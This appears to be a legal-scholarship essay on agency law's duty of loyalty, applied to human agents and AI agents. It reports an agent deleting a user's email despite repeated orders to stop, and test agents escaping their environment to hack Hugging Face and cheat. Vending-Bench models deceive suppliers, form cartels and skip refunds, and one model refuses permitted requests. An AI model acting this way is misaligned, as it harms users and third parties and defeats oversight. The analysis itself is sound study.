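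A test based on motive can be hard on victims, because it may let employers escape liability for some of the worst injuries. An employee who sexually assaults someone at work, for example, hardly ever does it for his employer's sake. English courts instead ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the employee's work, so they can hold an employer liable for a crime the employee committed purely for himself. American law, as Horton noted, holds employers to a stricter standard when supervisors harass their subordinates, because the employer gave the supervisors the power they abused. An employee's wish to serve the employer is therefore a reason to hold the employer liable, but liability does not always require it.

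Section 7.07 also applies only to employees, meaning agents whose principal has the right to control how they do the work. The property agent in the warehouse example is probably not an employee, so if she knocked down a cyclist while speeding to a viewing, the importer might well owe the cyclist nothing. If she were an employee, the importer would have to pay, and her eagerness to get there first would strengthen the cyclist's case.

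### Stealing for a company and stealing from it

An agent's zeal tends to make her principal answerable, and her betrayal sometimes releases the principal. The law normally attributes an agent's acts and relevant knowledge to the principal because, in DeMott's account, an agent who deals with outsiders is an extension of the principal's legal personality. The adverse interest exception stops this attribution when the agent has completely turned against the principal.

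New York's highest court explained how completely in a case about Refco, once a leading broker in futures and currencies. Its chief executive had arranged loans, apparently starting in 1998, that hid hundreds of millions of dollars in bad debts. Refco sold shares to the public in August 2005, revealed the loans in October and soon filed for bankruptcy. A trustee acting for some of its creditors sued Refco's accountants, lawyers and investment banks, alleging that they had helped with the fraud or negligently failed to discover it.

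The defendants relied on the rule that courts do not help one wrongdoer sue another. The trustee was bringing Refco's own claims, so he could not win if the managers' fraud counted as Refco's. He replied that the managers had acted for their own benefit, which he said brought them within an exception for disloyal agents. But Read (2010), in *Kirschner v KPMG LLP*, refused to widen that exception. A conflict of interest is not enough for it to apply. The agent must have "totally abandoned" the principal's interests and be acting entirely for himself or someone else.

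A federal judge had already found that, by the trustee's own account, Refco's managers stole for the company rather than from it. They sold their shares at inflated prices, so the buyers bore the loss while Refco benefited from appearing healthy. The company's collapse did not help the trustee, because the judge looked at the fraud's short-term effect on Refco and disregarded the harm from its discovery.

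The exception is narrow because the law presumes that agents tell their principals what they know. That presumption is absurd when an agent is looting the principal, since disclosure would expose the agent. An agent who cheats outsiders on the principal's behalf has no such reason to stay silent. Read added that attribution encourages principals to choose honest agents and delegate with care.

The adverse interest exception therefore covers much less than the duty of loyalty. Boardman broke the no-conflict rule, but he made £47,000 for the trust and so had not totally abandoned it. Many other disloyal agents have not totally abandoned their principals either. They may have to give up their profits, but outsiders can still treat their acts as the principal's.

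In *Gleason v. Seaboard Air Line Railway Company* (1929), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a principal is liable for fraudulent statements an agent makes within his authority, even if the agent secretly meant to benefit only himself. A person who relies on what a railway's agent tells him cannot see the agent's motives, just as he could not read a bus driver's card.

Still, the general tendency is clear. Serving the principal makes it more likely that the principal must answer to outsiders, and acting wholly against the principal makes it less likely. If excessive zeal were simply a kind of disloyalty, it would be strange for the law to treat the two in opposite ways. Their typical victims differ as well, since a disloyal agent usually wrongs the principal, while an overzealous one often wrongs somebody else. (Often, not always: Refco's managers had plenty of self-interest and hurt outsiders,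 and the property agent who pays £530,000 has none and hurts her client.)

### Who can complain

DeMott separates the consequences of an agent's conduct for outsiders from the rights and duties between principal and agent, which include the duty of loyalty. The agent owes this duty to the principal. Only the principal, or someone suing on the principal's behalf, can enforce it.

That makes loyalty a poor protection against zeal. Suppose the London General's driver had blocked other buses every day for a year without an accident, and his takings had gone up. The company would have lost nothing and would not have wanted to complain. If loyalty were the only limit on the driver, his rivals would have had to rely on the company to sue him, even though he was making it money.

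A principal also cannot consent on an outsider's behalf. The importer can approve the purchase at £530,000 because the money is its own. If its agent threatened to break the seller's windows unless he dropped his price, the importer could forgive her for acting without instructions, but it could not waive the seller's right to be free from threats. Outsiders therefore need rights that they can enforce themselves and that the principal cannot waive.

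Vicarious liability gives injured outsiders a claim against someone who can usually pay. The company has a reason to dismiss drivers who ignore the card only because claims like the one in *Limpus* make obstruction expensive. English law even lets an employer recover from a careless employee what it had to pay his victim, though for breach of his duty of care and not for disloyalty.

This argument shows that a limit inside the duty of loyalty could never replace the outsiders' rights. Once they have those rights, the extra limit is less necessary. The argument does not prove the narrow reading, though, because one act can breach duties to two people. Gold could say that the bus driver wronged the plaintiff by causing the accident and was disloyal to the company by breaking the law in its name.

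The distinction also matters for AI agents, although they are software and cannot be sued. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists' current methods overlook loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add both to the training that aligns AI systems with human values. But one of their examples is a user who orders 200,000 social media posts falsely claiming that American politicians are paid by foreign powers. An AI agent loyal only to that user would write them all. Desai and Riedl look to other parts of the training to prevent this kind of misuse.

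### The lawyer's duty to the client and to everyone else

The legal profession praises zeal more than most. Wendel, in *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers*, bets that nine out of ten American lawyers would sum up their role as "zealous advocacy within the bounds of the law". The phrase comes from the American Bar Association's 1969 code. The Association left it out of the Model Rules it adopted in 1983, on which the states now base their own rules. Lawyers also like to quote Lord Brougham, who defended George IV's wife Caroline against charges of adultery. He said an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", his client, and must disregard the destruction he may bring on others.

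The Model Rules do not go that far, and they deal with conflicts and excess in different places. Rules 1.7 to 1.10 cover conflicts of interest. A lawyer may not represent a client if there is a significant risk that her own interests, or her duties to another client or a third person, will limit what she does for that client. Rules 3.1 to 4.4 mostly cover conduct towards courts and other people. A lawyer may not bring frivolous claims, offer evidence she knows to be false, hide evidence unlawfully or lie to the other side. Rule 4.4 forbids means that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone. This leaves a good deal of room for zeal, because the rule allows a humiliating cross-examination if it may help win the case.

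The rules on consent fit the argument about who can complain. A client can consent to most conflicts of interest if the lawyer explains them properly and the consent is confirmed in writing, but a client can't permit a lawyer to use false evidence, because the lawyer would be deceiving the court.

How a code is arranged cannot settle whether its limits on conduct are part of the duty of loyalty. Wendel compares three theories that would explain those limits, using an example from another law professor, Paul Tremblay. The president of a start-up wants to hire two software engineers as independent contractors to save the company payroll taxes and insurance premiums, though the law plainly treats them as employees. The engineers are delighted because they will get stock options, and in Wendel's version there is no crime or fraud. Tremblay thinks the company's lawyer may draft the contracts once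 she has explained the risks.

Wendel discusses a theory, taken from Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, that a lawyer has two commissions. She serves the client, but she also has duties to the court or the legal system, which prevail when the two conflict. An overzealous lawyer would then be disloyal to the court, though not to her client. Wendel accepts that the ban on false evidence fits this theory, but he objects that a lawyer has to balance most of her duties to non-clients against her duties to the client, rather than simply let them override those duties.

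Paul Miller and Gold describe another kind of fiduciary, who serves a purpose instead of a person. For example, the directors of a company founded to develop renewable energy would be disloyal to that purpose if they bought an oil business. Lawyers might similarly have a mandate to promote justice, which excessive zeal for a client would betray. Wendel used to describe lawyers as quasi-public officials and still sees some truth in that, but he rejects this theory of their fiduciary duties. Whatever American lawyers say publicly, they have never accepted that they work for anyone but their clients.

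Wendel prefers a modified version of Gold's idea that the limits are internal to loyalty. Gold relied on the example of a friend who would steal a kidney, but Wendel points out that the limit there still comes from outside the friendship, from the person who owns the kidney. He looks instead at the client's own legal powers. An agent cannot have more power than her principal. The start-up has no power to turn employees into contractors by calling them that, so its lawyer cannot do so by drafting contracts. Wendel compares her duty to an aircraft with a range of 1,500 miles, which stops because it runs out of fuel, not because it hits a wall. He concludes that she must refuse to draft the contracts.

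This argument is ingenious, and it explains why she should refuse even though both parties to the contracts are happy, but it is an argument about authority. Wendel himself calls acts beyond the client's lawful powers "in a sense" ultra vires (outside a person's legal powers), and he treats the conflict rules for lawyers as a good example of Conaglen's theory. A supporter of the narrow reading could agree with him about the start-up and say that the lawyer had no authority to draft the contracts, whatever her loyalty required.

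It also works best for documents meant to change someone's legal position. Much overzealous lawyering is different, such as harassing a witness or burying an opponent in pointless requests. Lawyers also face some limits that their clients do not. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer must tell the court about a binding precedent against her client if the other side has missed it. The rule does not apply to a client who argues his own case, so the lawyer's duty cannot come from a gap in the client's powers, and it looks much more like a duty to the court.

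## The deleted inbox: an AI agent that acted without approval

Judges could ask the directors in *Eclairs* and *Howard Smith* what they had been trying to do, and the plaintiff in *Limpus* could have sued the driver himself. Neither is possible with an AI agent. When one goes too far, it is therefore harder to say who was disloyal, or whether anyone was. A small but well-documented example comes from February 2026, when an AI agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. (Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend.)

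### "Do not do that"

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can sort email, manage a calendar and check its user in for flights. It ran on her own Mac mini, and she sent it instructions by WhatsApp. It had worked well for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant messages. She then asked it to look at her real inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added, "don't action until I tell you to".

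She later posted screenshots of what followed, which Landymore describes in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. OpenClaw announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February not on its list of messages to keep. Yue replied, "Do not do that", and then told it to stop. The agent next wrote about getting all the remaining old mail to "nuke it". She typed "STOP OPENCLAW". That also failed, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

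Accounts of the damage vary. Kate Crawford, a professor who studies AI, told a conference in Barcelona that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. In the screenshots, the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archived mail is not lost, and email services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small.

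Yue blamed a process called compaction. An AI agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when it reaches that limit, the program replaces the older text with a shorter version. Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat. It would have survived if it had been in the agent's separate memory file.

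Her explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why her later messages failed to stop the agent. Other users told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", which her longer messages perhaps did not trigger. Her explanation also fits badly with the agent's answer when she asked whether it remembered her instruction: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But that answer is weak evidence, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards from whatever text it has, including the user's complaint.

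### Who could have been disloyal?

OpenClaw could not have breached a legal duty of loyalty. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that software has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment. It proposes placing the duty on developers, who train the underlying models, and on deployers, who turn them into agents for users.

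At present these companies probably do not owe such a duty either. The brief expresses doubt that judges would impose one under existing agency law, because a principal must control the agent's actions, and users do not control the companies. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty and all four left the user with most of the risk of relying on the product. Greenwood thinks this is a commercial choice that some providers could profitably reverse. Companies that sell software to law firms, for example, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients might lose the legal privilege that keeps their communications secret.

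In Yue's case it is even harder to find a fiduciary, because she ran the program herself. OpenClaw's developers had published some code, and another organisation may have supplied the language model behind it. Neither seems to have undertaken to act exclusively on Yue's behalf, as the test in *Hopcraft* requires. Yue connected the agent to her email and decided what it could access. Her loss resembles that of someone who shreds her own papers by mishandling a machine, which involves no betrayal by anyone else.

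Even if a company had run the agent for her and promised to be loyal, there would have been no obvious rival interest, since nobody wanted her inbox emptied. The nearest candidate is the language model maker's interest in selling more usage. If it charged by the amount of text, it earned a little more each time the agent repeated its loop, much as a stockbroker earns more by trading more. But a customer who pays by use knows about the charge, and nothing suggests that it influenced the deletions.

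### Permission to suggest

Yue had given the agent the technical ability to delete her messages, but permission only to suggest deletions. A human assistant with the key to a filing cabinet is in the same position if his employer tells him to list the old files and wait. The agent had no implied permission to delete anything, because Yue had expressly told it to wait. The best argument to the contrary is that she was already having old mail archived from other accounts when she asked about this inbox "too", which might suggest that she wanted the same for it. But a principal's express instruction overrides any permission that might otherwise be implied, and her "Do not do that" removed any remaining doubt.

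The duty in section 8.09 of the Restatement, to stay within actual authority and obey lawful instructions, therefore fits best. A human assistant would have broken it even if he had forgotten Yue's instructions, just as the solicitors in *AIB* were liable for a payment they made by mistake. A court would ask what would have happened if he had followed those instructions. Yue would still have had her emails, so he would have to compensate her for their loss, but he would have no profit to hand over.

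The duty of care also matters, but it applies to the earlier decision to let an agent with such weak safeguards into an important inbox. Yue called this a "rookie mistake". A company that had set up the agent for her might well have been negligent to rely on a chat message that compaction could erase. The software's settings might also have counted against the company. Yue said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files and may have missed something.

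On Gold's view of loyalty, a human assistant who forgot the instruction would only be careless, but one who read "Do not do that" and carried on would be disloyal, because he knowingly overrode Yue's wishes. This distinction is difficult to apply to software. The developers did not know what Yue had asked for, so they cannot have chosen to disregard it. A court might one day treat messages to an agent as messages to the company that runs it, but the company would still not have decided to ignore them. Delaware's rule in *Massey* also depends on knowledge, so it raises the same difficulty.

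### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create a duty of loyalty by statute, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. It would bind a company only when an agent under its control acts for a user, and only for the task the user has delegated. Their model is the federal pensions law of 1974, which makes people fiduciaries "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. They list four obligations:

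1. Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. They must not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. They may use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
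4. For certain high-stakes actions, they must get the user's consent before the agent acts.

The obligations on disclosure, steering and data are versions of the no-conflict and no-profit rules. The brief explains the limit on data by analogy to a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information, which breaches her duty even if the client loses nothing. This is essentially the reasoning in *Boardman*.

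The consent obligation is different because it applies even if the company has nothing to gain. It is meant to prevent serious mistakes that are hard to reverse. The brief includes it in a "fiduciary framework", which someone with a thick view of loyalty could cite, but never argues that acting without consent is disloyal. It describes Yue's case as an agent going beyond the user's intent, not as a conflict of interest.

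The brief's main argument for a duty of loyalty would not apply to Yue's case anyway, because she could follow the deletions on her phone as they happened. The argument is that users seldom discover that an agent has favoured an affiliate, since they often cannot see which options it rejected or why, and that each user's loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Lord Eldon had the same worry long ago about betrayals that no court can detect.

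Whether the consent obligation would have saved Yue's emails depends on what counts as a high-stakes action. The obligation is not meant to cover everything an agent does, since having to ask permission each time would defeat the agent's purpose. Mass deletion of personal email could reasonably count, since it may be irreversible, but the law would have to say so. If it did, it would protect users better than Yue's instruction protected her. A company legally responsible for getting consent would have good reason to build the confirmation step into the program, where compaction could not remove it.

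Separately from the duty of loyalty, the brief recommends that companies report certain incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. These would include unauthorised actions, financial damage and harmful departures from a user's instructions. The brief's examples are an agent that deletes emails against instructions and one that books a costly partner hotel. This rule would cover Yue's case regardless of anyone's motive, if there were a company to report it, but the developers of an open-source program do not usually know what each copy is doing. The public learned about Yue's inbox because she posted about it, and months later a public register, the AI Incident Database, listed it as *Incident 1542* (2026).

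### Senator Warner's bill

The proposal closest to becoming law is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), which Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published as a discussion draft in June. It would make online platforms with more than 50 million American customers open their services to AI agents that users choose. In return, the agents would have to meet what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls "fiduciary-style duties".

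The draft calls an AI agent that a user has authorised a "custodial user agent". Such an agent may not manage the user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Separate clauses forbid conduct that will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or that is inconsistent with her directions or reasonable expectations. Another clause requires the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. The draft thus treats self-serving conduct, disobedience and carelessness as different wrongs, although it puts them in one list of duties.

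The clause on self-serving conduct is poorly drafted because it names the agent as the one who benefits, while a referral fee would benefit the company that provides the agent. The FTC, which would enforce the law, would probably read the clause to include the provider's benefit, because otherwise it would forbid almost nothing. Congress could fix the wording by adding two or three words.

The draft would treat someone like Yue, who operates an agent on her own behalf, as the agent's provider. The duties would therefore protect her, but she would also have to make sure that the agent complied with them. Even a commercial provider would only have to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes the agents' violations to the provider only if there is a "pattern or practice" of them, which one deleted inbox would probably not establish. Davis Wright Tremaine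 also notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

The draft is stricter than ordinary agency law because users cannot waive its duties by any form of consent. This strictness matters for conflicts of interest, since a provider could not escape the duty by getting the user to click a box. It matters much less for disobedience, because a user who approves a deletion has changed her directions.

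Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it later that month. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

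When he introduced the bill, Warner cited a much worse case of excess than Yue's. Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. The bill's duties to users would have given Hugging Face no claim, because it was not the agents' user. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported on 1 October that Senator Josh Hawley was preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. That bill would protect outsiders more directly, much as vicarious liability does.

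### Two expensive hotels

Genasci Smith and colleagues illustrate disloyalty with a travel-booking agent that reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without telling the user about cheaper places with better reviews. Davis Wright Tremaine gives a similar example with no affiliated hotel. A user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", and it books one that costs much more than she expected.

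Suppose that each user pays $600 a night when a $300 room would have suited her just as well. They have lost the same amount. But in the affiliated case the company behind the agent earns a commission, and if it owed the user loyalty, it would have to hand the commission over even if the room turned out to be worth $600. In the other case nobody profits from the mistake, and the dispute is about how much the word "good" allowed the agent to spend. That puts it in the same category as Yue's inbox, as a comparison of the proposed rules shows:

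| Proposed by | Rule | Affiliated hotel | Hotel booked by mistake | Deleted inbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Disclose commercial ties | Broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| | Do not steer users to affiliates | Broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| | Use data only for the task | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| | Get consent for high-stakes actions | Broken only if a booking counts | Broken only if a booking counts | Broken if mass deletion counts |
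| | Report harmful incidents | Report due | Report due if the departure was serious | Report due |
| Office of Sen. Mark Warner | No benefit to the agent at the user's expense | Broken if the provider's benefit counts | Not broken | Not broken |
| | No foreseeable harm to the user | Broken | Probably broken | Probably broken |
| | Follow directions and reasonable expectations | Probably broken | Probably broken | Broken |

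(For the inbox, the table assumes that a company was running the agent. As things were, there may have been nobody to break any of these rules.)

The two faults also need different remedies. A ban on commissions would not have saved Yue's emails, since there were no commissions. A confirmation step might have saved them all, but it would do less for the user with the affiliated hotel. She would probably find the price tolerable and approve the booking without seeing the better hotels the agent had left out.

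### Testing whether an agent is loyal

Greenwood's evaluation, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, starts from a written contract in which the provider accepts duties to act, to be loyal, to take care, to obey and to disclose, so it avoids the question of who owes loyalty by default. A second file records what the user has authorised, including spending limits, approved sellers and how far the agent may act alone. Loyalty then becomes a checkable promise, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it, and is separate from the promise to obey the user's limits.

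The April 2026 version has 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses. Seven automatic checks test for particular kinds of behaviour, and a language model then judges whether the whole response was what a fiduciary should have done. Greenwood gave the contract to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old, and ran the evaluation on it. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones.

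The check for conflicts of interest applied to only three of the 47 scenarios. The model passed all three, but three scenarios are too few to show much about its loyalty, even if loyalty only means avoiding conflicts of interest.

Two of the other checks do concern excessive means. The first is whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm, which is what Yue wanted. This check is based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, and the model passed it in all 47 scenarios. The second is whether the agent put a legal requirement ahead of a business's policy. It applied to three scenarios, and the model passed all three. The headline results include no separate score for overspending or disproportionate means.

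Greenwood singles out the model's failure to do enough. It sometimes refused requests within its authority, citing doubts about authorisation that the scenario did not justify. A test that penalised only excess would give such a model full marks, even though an agent that refuses to book a permitted hotel is of little use.

According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in other tests had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people. Good results on Greenwood's scenarios would also not rule out a repeat of Yue's accident. His model had its duties in its context, whereas OpenClaw, if Yue is right, had lost the relevant instruction. Yue's toy inbox was also a kind of test, and the agent had passed it for weeks before the accident.

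## Vending-Bench: an AI agent told to make as much money as it can

Summer Yue's agent broke a narrow instruction. An agent whose instruction is simply to make as much money as possible can follow it faithfully and still cheat people along the way. The best-known test of such an agent is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an AI model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. (The company behind the test also has AI agents running real machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).)

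### A year of selling snacks

A model starts with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and order stock by email, and it sets its own prices. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, and customers can ask for refunds at any time. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

The test was originally meant to check whether a model could run a simple business for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. Petersson also wanted to measure how well models could acquire capital, because an AI would need money in many of the scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

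Newer models are better at acquiring it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, gives these averages over six runs:

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

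### Invented quotes and unpaid bills

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth when Andon Labs tested it in November 2026, partly because it was too suspicious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude remembered the paper about the benchmark. Claude mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

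The three models Andon Labs tested in September were bolder. None of them colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 concealed it when suppliers sent the same shipment twice, a policy it had put in writing.

Opus 5, which competed in the Arena in the summer against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, behaved worse on most counts. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. It noticed that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. Over six runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring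 their emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, but Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that it suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Earlier in the year, the models' conduct improved and then worsened. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception in that model and less price-fixing than before. Opus 4.8 also earned much less, and in one run it sent more than $9,000 to a swindler for a "membership". Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a step back. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with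 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It called price-fixing illegal and unethical "even in a simulation", then proposed it under the name of market stabilisation. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so.

Newer models therefore collude less, at least on the September results, but they have not stopped cheating suppliers. How they would treat real people is less certain. Fable 5 knew that its customers were simulated and gave that as a reason for not paying them. But a different company got bad behaviour with real strangers. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and a directive to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet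 forum and sent them spam. (The company voided the invoices.)

In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord over a similar trick, inventing a higher offer from someone else. If a person had run one of these vending machines for an employer, the deceived suppliers could probably have sued both the person and the employer. Whether the person would also have been disloyal to the employer depends on what happened to the gains.

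### Who ends up with the money

The simulation has no employer. Even in Project Vend, an experiment with a real machine in Anthropic's office, the prompt began "You are the owner of a vending machine" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Project Vend*). An owner has no principal and may keep what she earns, so the conflict rules, which apply only when the money belongs to someone else, do not apply to her.

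Suppose the furniture importer puts a vending machine in its new warehouse and pays a software company £40 a month for an AI agent to run it. The company has promised in the contract to be loyal. The importer supplies £500 and tells the agent to make as much money as it can. A year later the balance is £9,000.

If the £9,000 is in the importer's account, the company has complied with the no-profit rule, because it has gained only the £40 a month the importer agreed to. Boardman had to pay because he had made £75,000 for himself. The company has still complied with this rule if the agent earned part of the £9,000 by inventing quotes. The suppliers may have a claim to some of the money, but the importer cannot complain that the company kept it.

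Holding the money does little to show whether an agent has a conflict of interest, though. The agent may need to control an account to pay suppliers, and a human agent may hold her principal's money for the same reason if she keeps it separate from her own and accounts for it. Conversely, the company may profit from a purchase even if all the takings go to the importer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and chooses the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. The user gets the item and may never learn of the cheaper offer, but the choice is still an ordinary breach of the no-conflict rule.

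Timing also matters, because the agent has good reason to hold a cash float, the passwords to suppliers' websites and a record of what sells only while the machine is running. If the company keeps the last £300 after the importer cancels the contract, or uses the sales records to set prices for a competitor's machine, someone other than the importer benefits from what the agent kept. At roughly that point, a gain made for the user begins to look like a rival interest, because the user's work no longer requires the agent to keep it and keeping it serves somebody else.

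Both halves of that test are necessary. A company that forgets to delete an old password has been careless, and perhaps has failed to account properly, but nobody benefits from its mistake. A human agent may lawfully keep the skill she gained on the job, and under the Restatement she may compete with her former principal once the agency ends, though she may not use his secrets. A provider whose engineers learn general lessons about building better vending agents is probably in the same position. But if it trains a model on the importer's confidential sales figures, it ought to have asked for consent.

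The same signs can appear before the contract ends. An agent might delay returning money when asked, or collect access it could not need for selling crisps, such as the payroll password. Having that password is outside its authority, but whether it is also a sign of disloyalty depends on who could use it and for what.

### Being hard to replace

The provider earns £40 for every month the importer stays, so it gains if the importer finds leaving difficult. But the importer may also be reluctant to leave because the agent is good, just as an employer may dread losing a good salesman, and that involves no disloyalty. A fair way to tell whether there is a conflict is to imagine that the importer switches providers tomorrow. If it loses only the old agent's skill, there is no conflict. If it also loses supplier contacts, records or contracts that the agent obtained on its behalf, the old provider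 has kept something that belongs to the importer and can use it to discourage the importer from leaving.

Andon Labs quotes Fable 5's plan to sell stock wholesale to one of its competitors, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If the importer's agent did this and the competitor's contract was with the importer, the influence would belong to the importer. The competitor might well complain, and so might a competition authority, but the agent would not have breached its duty of loyalty. It would be different if the competitor dealt with the provider and would follow it elsewhere when the importer left. Influence can also serve two people at once, as the extra votes in *Hogg v Cramphorn* protected both the company and the Colonel's control of it.

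For the three kinds of gain, the results are these:

| Gain | Belongs to the importer | Looks like a rival interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | In its account, or in a float that the agent uses to buy stock | The provider keeps the float after the contract ends |
| Access | Supplier logins that the importer can take back at any time | The provider keeps the logins and orders for another customer |
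| Influence | The competitor's supply contract is with the importer | The contract is with the provider, which can threaten to take it away |

The importer can give informed consent to anything in the right-hand column. Providers often take a share of the profits or keep data, and customers often accept this in exchange for a lower price.

### Can software have a rival interest?

So far every rival interest has belonged to a company. Human agents also want things for themselves, such as money, leisure and a good reputation, and the conflict rules exist largely for this reason. Kolt argues that an AI agent may lack such self-interest and still fail its user. He treats loyalty as part of the wider problem of getting AI agents to pursue their goals reliably and safely. He also quotes Matthew Oliver, a lawyer who has written on contracts made by algorithms, as saying that a programmer would create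 a conflict by making an AI care about its own resources.

Some of the vending prompts come close to doing that. The agent in Project Vend was told that it would "go bankrupt" if its balance fell below zero. In the Arena runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, unprofitable agents were threatened with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model. A model that behaves as though it minds being shut down has something to protect besides its owner's business, although a threat in a prompt does not prove that it minds.

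For most decisions that would not matter, because a high balance is good for both the agent and the owner. An importer who wrote the threat could hardly object to it, just as a principal could hardly object to a success fee he offered. The problem arises when the balance and the owner's wealth differ, as with GPT-6 Sol's unpaid goods. Not paying a supplier leaves more money in the bank, but a real owner would still owe the debt and might face a lawsuit. The same is true of the refunds that Opus 5 ignored. An employee who hid unpaid bills until after his annual review to keep his job would have let his own interest sway him, and most lawyers would call that disloyal.

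This does not show that either model had such an interest. It may have read the instruction literally and tried to maximise the balance because the prompt told it to, in which case it misjudged what the owner wanted. It may also have been reward-seeking, which is the tendency of a model to aim at whatever its grader in training would score highly. Vending-Bench cannot distinguish these three explanations, because the balance is both the owner's stated goal and the score. Andon Labs suspects that training is the cause. It thinks models misbehave if their training rewarded them for it, and then find ways to avoid thinking of themselves as bad.

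This uncertainty is a problem for the narrow reading of loyalty. When the agent is a person, courts avoid the problem by looking at outward facts, such as a commission or a shareholding, instead of asking what the agent felt. They could do the same for AI agents by looking at the provider's fee and its contracts with suppliers, which are documented, since nobody can yet tell from a model's conduct whether it "cares" about its balance.

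### The principal's benefit, within the law

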